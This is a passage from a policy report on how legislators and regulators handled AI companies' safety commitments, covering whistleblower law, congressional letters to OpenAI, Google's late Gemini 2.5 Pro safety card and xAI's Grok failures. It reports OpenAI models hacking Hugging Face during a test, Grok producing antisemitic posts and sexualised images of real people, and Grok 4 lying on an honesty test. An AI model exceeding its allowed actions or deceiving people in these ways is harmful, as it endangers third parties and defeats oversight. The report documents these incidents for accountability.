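SB 53 now bars developers from using agreements like OpenAI's to stop covered safety employees from making the reports the law protects. This narrow protection would have done little for Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public as well as the authorities.

Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger federal protection, point out that SB 53 protects a safety disclosure only if it concerns a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. But covered employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself, and a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework. This second protection could be more useful to an employee who has seen their company skip a test it promised to run.

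Winshell wrote in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. "Illusion" is too harsh a word for the protections given to safety staff, but it fairly describes those given to many of their colleagues. Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified for protection.

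Even covered employees may struggle to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation. An outsider can't tell which account is true, and other employees may decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk.

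The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Private-sector workers generally have protection only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most AI safety warnings fall outside these. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who work on AI when they warn of a substantial and specific danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and employers could not force them to take a retaliation claim to private arbitration, which OpenAI's exit papers required for disputes.

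Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress must pass every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In early December the defence bill was still before Congress. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

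## US Senate letters and testimony by former staff

Altman received three letters from members of Congress within three weeks in the summer of 2024. One was from Grassley, who wrote about OpenAI's exit agreements and introduced a whistleblower bill nine months later.

### Three letters to Altman

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, and four colleagues sent the first letter on 22 July, with 12 questions for OpenAI to answer by 13 August (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20% compute pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power it was giving to safety research. They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to drop any other terms that could be used to punish critics, such as the power to exclude former staff from tender offers. They also asked about model theft, testing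 by outside experts and monitoring after release, and requested documentation of how OpenAI planned to meet the White House commitments.

Kwon replied on 31 July, two weeks early. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reported that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources. This promise was easy to give because the senators had described the pledge as 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety", which was looser than the 2023 wording. Altman posted about the 20% on X the day after Kwon's reply.

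Kwon also gave the senators new information, which Warren and Trahan (2024) quoted in their own letter on 8 August. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff in March, and that a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. The company was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model. Kwon also said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees. In May it had not released people whose clauses were mutual, so either it had done so since or Kwon overstated what it had done.

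Grassley, a Republican, was then the senior minority member of the Senate Budget Committee. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. In his letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) put three questions to Altman, with a deadline of 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and could he have copies of the new versions?
- How many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed it?
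- How many SEC investigations had the company faced in that time, and how had they ended?

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Grassley publicly. Kwon's letter to Schatz partly answered the first question by saying that OpenAI had updated its documents in July, but Warren and Trahan were still asking for copies a week after Grassley wrote. The second question was the most useful, because a list of requests would have shown how OpenAI used the consent requirement described in the SEC complaint. An empty list would have been harder to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to report or been afraid to ask.

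Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, concentrated on what Kwon had left vague. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked what the capability threshold was for the Deployment Safety Board and whether the AI Safety Institute could delay or stop a release. They requested a list of every product that had bypassed safety review, and cited the early test of GPT-4 in Bing, which Microsoft had first denied and then admitted. They also raised Altman's private investments. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from a start-up in which Altman had personally invested more than $1 million.

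OpenAI was given until 22 August to reply and is not known to have done so. It had quickly given Schatz general assurances, but answering the later letters meant disclosing figures, internal documents and details of its chief executive's finances, which carries more legal risk.

### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard four people who had worked at or helped govern AI companies. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The subcommittee had already held five hearings on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to hold hearing on artificial intelligence regulation*, from Blumenthal's office.

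William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, gave the most specific account. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes long periods when security flaws would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get around access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. The White House commitments include protecting unreleased models from theft, so these flaws could be evidence of a broken promise. But Saunders did not date them, and some or all may have existed before the commitments were made in July 2023.

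Saunders also testified that Superalignment's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed", which supports Kahn's reporting on the compute pledge. He thought it plausible that an AGI system would be built within three years and doubted that OpenAI would be ready, because it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its tests for dangerous abilities. He asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, an independent oversight body, and mandatory testing by third parties before and after release.

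Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when she voted to dismiss Altman. That gave her a much better view of the company's leadership than Saunders had, but her written statement contains less about it. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, wrote that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", and did not describe an episode. Her main argument concerned the whole industry. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is, and companies are under heavy pressure to release quickly, so in some of them the launch date determines how much safety work gets done. That is plausible, and former OpenAI staff had told the press much the same about GPT-4o, but in her statement it is an inference from incentives. Her requests were more detailed than Saunders's. They included:

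- transparency requirements covering tests, internal use of models and real-world incidents;
- a federal authority to license independent auditors;
- whistleblower protection for concerns that existing law does not cover;
- clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

Margaret Mitchell had worked at Microsoft and then at Google, where she started a team on the ethics of AI. By the time of the hearing she was at Hugging Face. In *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), she explained that Google rewarded staff with promotions and raises for launching things, so they had little reason to spend time foreseeing harm. Partly for this reason, she and her colleagues invented something they could launch, the model card, which critics now use to check developers' promises. Mitchell concluded that the industry would not produce careful documentation on its own, and asked Congress to require it, along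 with evidence that developers had researched foreseeable risks. She also wanted research grants and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent Meta from 2018 to 2023, on civic integrity and responsible AI teams that no longer existed when he testified. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) called voluntary self-regulation "a myth". His example was Facebook's decision in 2018 to show users fewer viral videos. The change left a gap for TikTok, and Facebook later reversed it to compete. The example illustrates well how rivals can weaken a voluntary policy, but it comes from social media. Harris considered the White House commitments positive but insufficient, and his testimony does not name any company that had broken them. He asked Congress to make AI companies liable for their products and to require hard-to-remove labels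 in AI-generated content. He also warned the senators about lobbyists who change every "shall" in a bill to "may" at the last minute.

### From chatbots to the Hugging Face attack

Hawley became a more powerful critic once Republicans took control of the Senate in 2025. That August, he used a Judiciary subcommittee he now chaired to investigate Meta's chatbots, including whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards, according to Sun Times News' *Hawley launches investigation into Meta for training its AI Chatbots*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reported that he demanded documents from OpenAI in September, two days after parents had testified about ChatGPT. Both inquiries focused more on harm to children than on testing pledges.

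Congress returned to the more extreme risks after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face during a test. Greg Casar, a Democratic House member from Texas, and 28 colleagues wrote to Altman on 10 August. In the letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), they posed 23 numbered questions, asked OpenAI to publish its logs and called for hearings. In two of the questions, they asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework and whether the safeguards required for that classification were in place before the test began.

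OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in a follow-up on 2 September. OpenAI had referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, and outside reports, including assessments by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but had not released the logs. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Casar listed nine groups of unanswered questions, including the classification question and whether OpenAI had told any law-enforcement or government agency about the attack. Because California law now requires OpenAI to follow its framework, a frank answer about classification could have become evidence against the company, so its lawyers had an obvious reason to avoid giving one.

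Blumenthal (2026), now in the minority, sent seven questions on 9 September and requested answers by 24 September. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted the METR and Redwood investigation or rejected any recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee. The legislators described the restrictions differently. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that the investigators had received data covering a single week. Casar wrote that the investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July and had six days of supervised access.

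Hawley wrote to Altman the same day, this time to open a formal investigation by a Homeland Security subcommittee that he chairs. He sent 16 questions and asked for documents by 1 October (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley accused the company of leaving details out of the technical report it had published in August. Another Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models.

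Responding to the senators, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told the Associated Press that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (carried by ABC News as *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). OpenAI is not known to have answered Blumenthal's or Hawley's questions, or Casar's second letter, by early December.

### What a subpoena would add

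The federal law against false statements covers committee investigations but generally not correspondence with individual members of Congress, so a company takes less legal risk in answering a member's letter than in responding to a committee investigation. Companies can also ignore these letters, and their executives can decline invitations to testify just as easily. In June 2026 Warren told the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had refused to appear.

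If a company defies a subpoena, the committee and then the full Senate can vote to refer the case to prosecutors for contempt of Congress. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance. A company can't answer a subpoena with only a link to a blog post, though its lawyers can negotiate over the scope of the demand for months.

Subpoenas can also help willing witnesses. A private confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a person from testifying to Congress, so a former employee who fears a lawsuit may prefer to be subpoenaed. The same could apply to METR and Redwood, which saw OpenAI's records under terms the company set.

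Of the legislators who wrote about the Hugging Face attack, Hawley was in the best position to seek a subpoena, because Casar and Blumenthal are in the minority. A Senate chair usually needs either the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote to issue one, but Hawley could probably have found Democratic votes, since Blumenthal was pressing OpenAI on the same subject. As far as is publicly known, no one has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack or held a public hearing with evidence from METR or former staff.

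In September, senators heard from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's investigators, but only in private. Bernie Sanders arranged the briefing, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Such a briefing can educate senators, but it leaves no sworn public testimony that a regulator or a court could use later.

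### Publicity or oversight

The letters can look like publicity. Legislators' offices post them online, and *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on Hawley's on the morning of 10 September, before he announced the investigation. Most of the allegations in the letters came from journalists, researchers or the companies themselves. When a deadline passed, legislators usually sent another letter or did nothing. Even supporters of Hawley's investigation called it "only a start", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026).

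The Schatz letter is the best counterexample. Within nine days, Kwon replied for OpenAI with a signed statement about compute, staff agreements and government testing, and Warren and Trahan could then press the company on the details. But it is hard to show that the letter changed OpenAI's conduct. The Integrity Line already existed, and OpenAI was already in talks with the AI Safety Institute when Kwon replied. The two signed an agreement in late August. The reply also gave outsiders no way to check the 20% promise.

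*Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, cites his 2024 letter to OpenAI as background to the bill. Three of the four witnesses at the September hearing had also asked for whistleblower protection, but Grassley was already working on the issue before they testified.

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy information about their systems before deployment, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), published by Senator Blumenthal's office. This resembles the outside scrutiny that Saunders and Toner wanted, but the two senators had proposed an independent oversight body in a framework published in September 2023, a year before the hearing. The testimony gave them evidence for an idea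 they already had. In his 2026 letter to Altman, Blumenthal also used the Hugging Face attack as an argument for the bill.

After his exchange with OpenAI, Casar agreed to sponsor the House version of a Sanders bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of any AI safety law before the November election as remote. Congress has not passed any of these three bills.

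## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the letter from UK parliamentarians

In August 2025 a group of British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it had signed the year before. Their complaint concerned one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to the public three weeks before publishing any document about its safety. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is based in London, but the politicians could not compel it to answer, just as a US senator writing alone could not compel OpenAI.

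### From the release to the letter

The main events all took place in 2025:

- 25 March: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".
- 2 April: A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, and Google had not answered questions about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, as Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported.
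- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental.
- 16 April: Google published a short card, 22 days after the release, for a version it now called a "preview".
- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with results from specific safety tests.
- Late June: Google published a longer technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models.
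- 29 August: PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, published the politicians' open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's plan for handling dangerous abilities, but omits their results, which critics most wanted. Its safety figures compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on ordinary content rules. The rate of violations was 3.6 percentage points lower for text, for example, and 4.2 points lower for questions about images. These figures don't show whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some of the evaluators were "outside of the model development team", but they may still have worked at Google.

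Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Bankston suspected Google had not finished its safety testing before the release. He also considered it possible that Google had the results but would not publish them until all its users had the model.

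Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and promised in the card that a report on dangerous abilities was "coming soon". It published the results 12 days later, so it had probably done most of the testing by mid-April, but this doesn't show that it had finished by the release on 25 March.

According to TIME, Google concluded in the April document that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google published the document 34 days after the public began using the model.

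### The Seoul wording on test results

Several of the Seoul commitments are relevant to the late model card. In AGORA's copy, companies agree to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. They also agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to provide "public transparency" about how they do so, within the limits already described.

None of these promises has a deadline. Google published a card after 22 days and test results after 34, so on a literal reading it reported what it had agreed to report. That reading is possible but not very attractive, because people need to know about a model's dangers when they start using it. PauseAI partly accepted it. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background paper for the letter, describes the late report as violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks.

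There is also a reasonable case for allowing companies a few weeks after release to publish their reports, since a same-day deadline could lead safety staff to rush their tests or neglect more urgent work. However, the commitments already require companies to assess the risks before deployment, so by the day of release they should only have the results left to write up.

Nolan and Kahn also pointed to two older pledges, the White House commitments and the code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies had adopted in October 2023, which contains a similar promise to report capabilities and limitations. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of the current frontier, which put it within the scope of the White House commitments. Their phrase "public releases" also makes it harder than the Seoul text does to argue that an experimental model doesn't count. But they set no deadline either,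 so they don't settle whether three weeks was too long.

### Whether governments had tested the model

PauseAI considered Google's silence about government testing the clearer breach. Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, companies are to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing the risks of their models. Google did not answer when reporters asked about government involvement. Its 28 April update mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, and according to PauseAI, the later technical reports did not name them either.

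PauseAI concluded that Google had "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. "Explicitly" goes too far, because the paragraph does not require an explanation for each model, set a date, or oblige a company to answer journalists. A general description in a safety framework might satisfy it. Even so, a yes or no answer would have revealed very little of commercial value, and refusing to give one is hard to reconcile with public transparency.

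On the day the letter came out, Google finally told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and a "diverse group of external experts", including the testing firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME gave no dates for the three firms' tests.

Google also told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul. It said that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". All of that can be true, but anyone who read only this statement would probably assume that the institute had tested the model before the public could use it.

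The late access was not a clear breach of the Seoul text, under which companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The evaluators listed include independent testers and a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google has its headquarters in the United States, so the UK had no special claim to early access. Google has not publicly said whether the US AI Safety Institute tested the model before release.

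The British politicians still had good reason to object. A test done after a release can't inform the decision to release, and Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK institute for evaluation.

### Whether an experimental release counts

In April, Doshi defended Google on the grounds that the release was experimental. According to TIME's summary, Google uses experimental releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and then publishes a model card when the finished product launches. Software companies have run trials like this for decades. If Google had given the model to a few thousand volunteers, hardly anyone would have called that a deployment.

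But days before Doshi spoke, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

The Seoul text has no exception for experiments or previews, but it does not define "deploy", which leaves Google some room to argue. The politicians say that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense", and their reading is much closer to the word's normal meaning. On Google's view, a company could delay its model card for as long as it labelled the product "experimental".

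Google's own card also undermines the distinction. The card's benchmark scores for the preview came from the experimental version of 25 March, so Google evidently thought the two versions were similar enough to share results. Google also published the card while the model was still a preview, earlier than Doshi's explanation had suggested.

Google could fairly object that other companies were doing no better, and some were doing worse. TIME noted that xAI had not published any safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, added that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. OpenAI had also declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model",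 but Google could not have used that excuse for a model it was promoting as the best available.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had other apparent violations in mind but focused on Google because DeepMind was close by. Its choice of Google therefore isn't evidence of which company had the worst record. That doesn't excuse Google, since each company had made the promise for itself.

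### The letter and the government's answers

PauseAI had been pressing the same complaint for months. It announced a protest for 30 June in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, and its volunteers emailed their members of Parliament (MPs) to ask them to sign the letter. TIME and Nolan each counted 60 signatories, and the page with PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later showed 63. (Both news reports also date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place that May.)

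The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. Only 14 of the 63 were MPs, about 2% of the House of Commons. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, and the remaining 27 belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked it to do three things:

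- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers were involved, and exactly when they did their testing.

These requests closely match the gaps in the Seoul text. The signatories wrote as if Google had broken a precise promise, but they were asking it to make a more specific commitment than the one it had signed.

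No formal reply from Google to the letter has become public, but the company has made statements to the press. Ministers are not known to have responded either, though they had already faced questions in Parliament about the same complaint.

On 24 June an MP asked whether the science secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with its safety commitments. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied on 2 July that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing their safety frameworks with all major developers, according to *Google* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. She also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published.

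That same day, an MP asked more directly whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's answer on 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, repeated the first one word for word. The government did not state a view on Google's conduct.

Viscount Colville, who later signed the letter, raised the case in the House of Lords on 21 July. He told the minister, Lord Vallance, that Google had promised at the 2023 Bletchley summit not to release advanced models without a safety card explaining "how they had been tested and by whom". Google had in fact made its promise at Seoul, and it was much less strict. In his reply, Vallance praised UK AISI's work with companies but did not correct Colville or mention Google (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

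The letter did not change the government's position. When an MP asked in October about making pre-deployment tests compulsory, the government replied that UK AISI evaluates models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Iqbal Mohamed, another signatory, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December and thanked two members of PauseAI for helping him prepare. He complained that the institute "relies on companies' good will" and urged the government to introduce an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

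Two signatories of the letter had a chance to raise it with Google in January 2026, when Alexandria Walden, the company's global head of human rights, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, Sir Desmond Swayne asked her how people could know that a service used AI, and Baroness Kennedy asked who was responsible for false answers. Neither mentioned Gemini 2.5 Pro or the letter.

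### Gemini 3 and the question of credit

Google handled its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, much better:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 25 March 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| First model card | 22 days later | Same day |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | 34 days later | Same month |
| Outside testers first named | Five months later, in a statement to TIME | At launch |
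| UK AISI's access | After release | Before release |

When Google named testers for Gemini 3, it included the three firms it had named to TIME. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), published on Google DeepMind's website in December, named them again.

In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, as the MP assumed Google had. The minister declined to say, replying that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public therefore depends largely on the companies to disclose government testing, so a vague promise to disclose it is a real weakness.

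The timing gives PauseAI some grounds for claiming credit. The signatories had complained about a late card, unnamed testers and silence over government testing, and within three months Google had put all three right for its most important model. But several other explanations fit the same facts:

- Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models before 2.5 Pro, so early access to Gemini 3 may have been a return to its usual practice.
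- Reporters and policy experts had criticised the missing card since April, well before the letter.
- Google and the British government were moving towards closer cooperation. In December 2025 they announced a research partnership that, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, built on two years of collaboration, including work on testing models.
- California's governor signed SB 53 a month after the letter. From January 2026 the law would require a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deployed a new frontier model, and the largest developers would have to describe the role of outside evaluators.

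The letter probably added to the pressure on Google, but no public evidence shows that it changed the company's plans for Gemini 3. There is better evidence that it led Google to answer the question about UK AISI. Google had avoided that question since early April, and answered it when TIME asked again for its article about the letter.

Gemini 3 is also only one release, and Google's good conduct there may not extend to the Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026. By then the company was releasing models much faster. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) described a record pace for the smaller models in September, before the Gemini 4 releases. In the April 2025 card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family. If it still follows that policy, releasing more models in each family will leave more of them with only a short card.

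## xAI's missed deadline and the failures of Grok

xAI took longer than Google to document its flagship model of 2025, and it also missed a deadline of its own for publishing a safety framework. No authority is known to have acted over either lapse. Regulators moved much faster when xAI's chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people.

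### The framework deadline

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. It published a draft dated 10 February that had placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", where the limits should have been. xAI (2025) also restricted the draft to future models "not currently in development". That month, The Midas Project (2025), one of the groups OpenAI later subpoenaed, counted xAI among the companies that had not fully kept the Seoul commitments.

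In the draft, xAI wrote that it planned to release "an updated version of this policy within three months", which meant by 10 May. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that the company had missed the deadline, and credited The Midas Project with noticing. (The article wrongly places the draft at the Seoul summit, which took place nine months before the draft.) xAI had reissued the draft on 20 February with the same three-month promise, which arguably moved the deadline to 20 May, but it missed that date too. The final framework is dated 20 August, 102 days after the first deadline.

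xAI had only said that it "planned" to publish an update, and a late policy document does no harm in itself. The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July, when its only published framework was a draft that might not even have applied to the model.

The final version is more concrete than the draft in some respects. xAI (2025) identified five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon and described filters that block help with them. It also set a real limit, which is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. But xAI dropped the draft's example limits on what a model could know or do, and Grok 4 exceeded all five of those for which the company published a score in August 2025:

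| Test | Example limit in the February draft | Grok 4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 87% |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in lab protocols) | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity knowledge) | 50% | 79% |

This is a rough comparison. The limits were only examples, and xAI switched off Grok 4's safeguards for these tests, whereas the draft seems to envision testing with them on. It's also reasonable to judge a model by both what it knows and what it refuses to do. Still, a reader of the draft would have expected scores like these to raise questions before the release, and the final framework no longer included a number to check them against.

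xAI also softened some of its verbs. In February it wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe and would shut down a system that made one materially more likely. By August it "may" do these things if it decides they are warranted.

xAI set its limit for the risk of losing control of a model using MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. xAI considers a model acceptable if it lies less than half the time, and Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems right, since a model could answer a questionnaire truthfully and still act dangerously when given control of a computer.

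### Grok 4 without a model card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with an hour-long demonstration in which Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). There was no model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote eight days later that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed or would be released.

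Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". According to Futurism, Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such documents. Both worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that the card was missing. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who was considering building on Grok 4, made the same complaint.

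Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Six weeks after the launch, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported some. These results support Hendrycks's claim, though the card doesn't show which tests xAI had finished before the release.

xAI identified Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern. The web version of Grok 4 scored 71% on the virology test, where human experts average 22%. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, but did not say when. For six weeks, outside researchers therefore could not know whether the public was using the model with those filters in place.

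It is hard to call this a clear breach of a promise, because xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for such reports. But xAI plainly broke an industry custom, which Google and OpenAI were also following rather loosely in 2025.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July, the day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the chatbot had been "too eager to please". xAI apologised "for the horrific behavior many experienced" and, on 12 July, blamed a set of instructions, one of which told Grok it was not afraid to offend people.

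Grok 4 had related problems. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and repeated it. It sometimes answered questions about its opinion by looking up what Musk or xAI had said and giving that as its own. xAI said on X that it had "tweaked the prompts" and published the details.

Willison relayed a good objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change of instructions could not push other companies' models into racism, so the fault probably lay deeper in xAI's approach to safety. xAI changed the instructions quickly and published them, which let outsiders inspect the change, but neither step shows that it had fixed the underlying weakness.

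The posts brought little regulatory action. Most antisemitic speech is legal in the United States, where xAI is based. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts that week, but because they insulted President Erdoğan, which is a crime in Turkey.

### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so in public replies. WIRED reported that it produced thousands of sexualised images of women and children. X first responded by warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk complained that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

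Authorities in several countries acted within a month:

| Authority | First steps in January 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporary blocks on Grok | National rules on online content |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Investigation of X, opened on 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, then a cease-and-desist letter to xAI | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices |
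| European Commission | Formal proceedings against X, opened on 26 January | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |

The two blocks were binding and took effect at once, but both countries restored access within weeks, after X offered safeguards. A cease-and-desist letter is a demand to stop doing something, and only a court can turn it into an order. The Commission opened proceedings, but that did not establish a breach. WIRED reported that at least 37 US attorneys general also wrote to xAI demanding better protection for women and children. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* noted that the UK's data-protection regulator had opened a separate investigation.

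Under pressure, X said in mid-January that Grok would stop "undressing" images of real people in places where doing so is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" and continued investigating.

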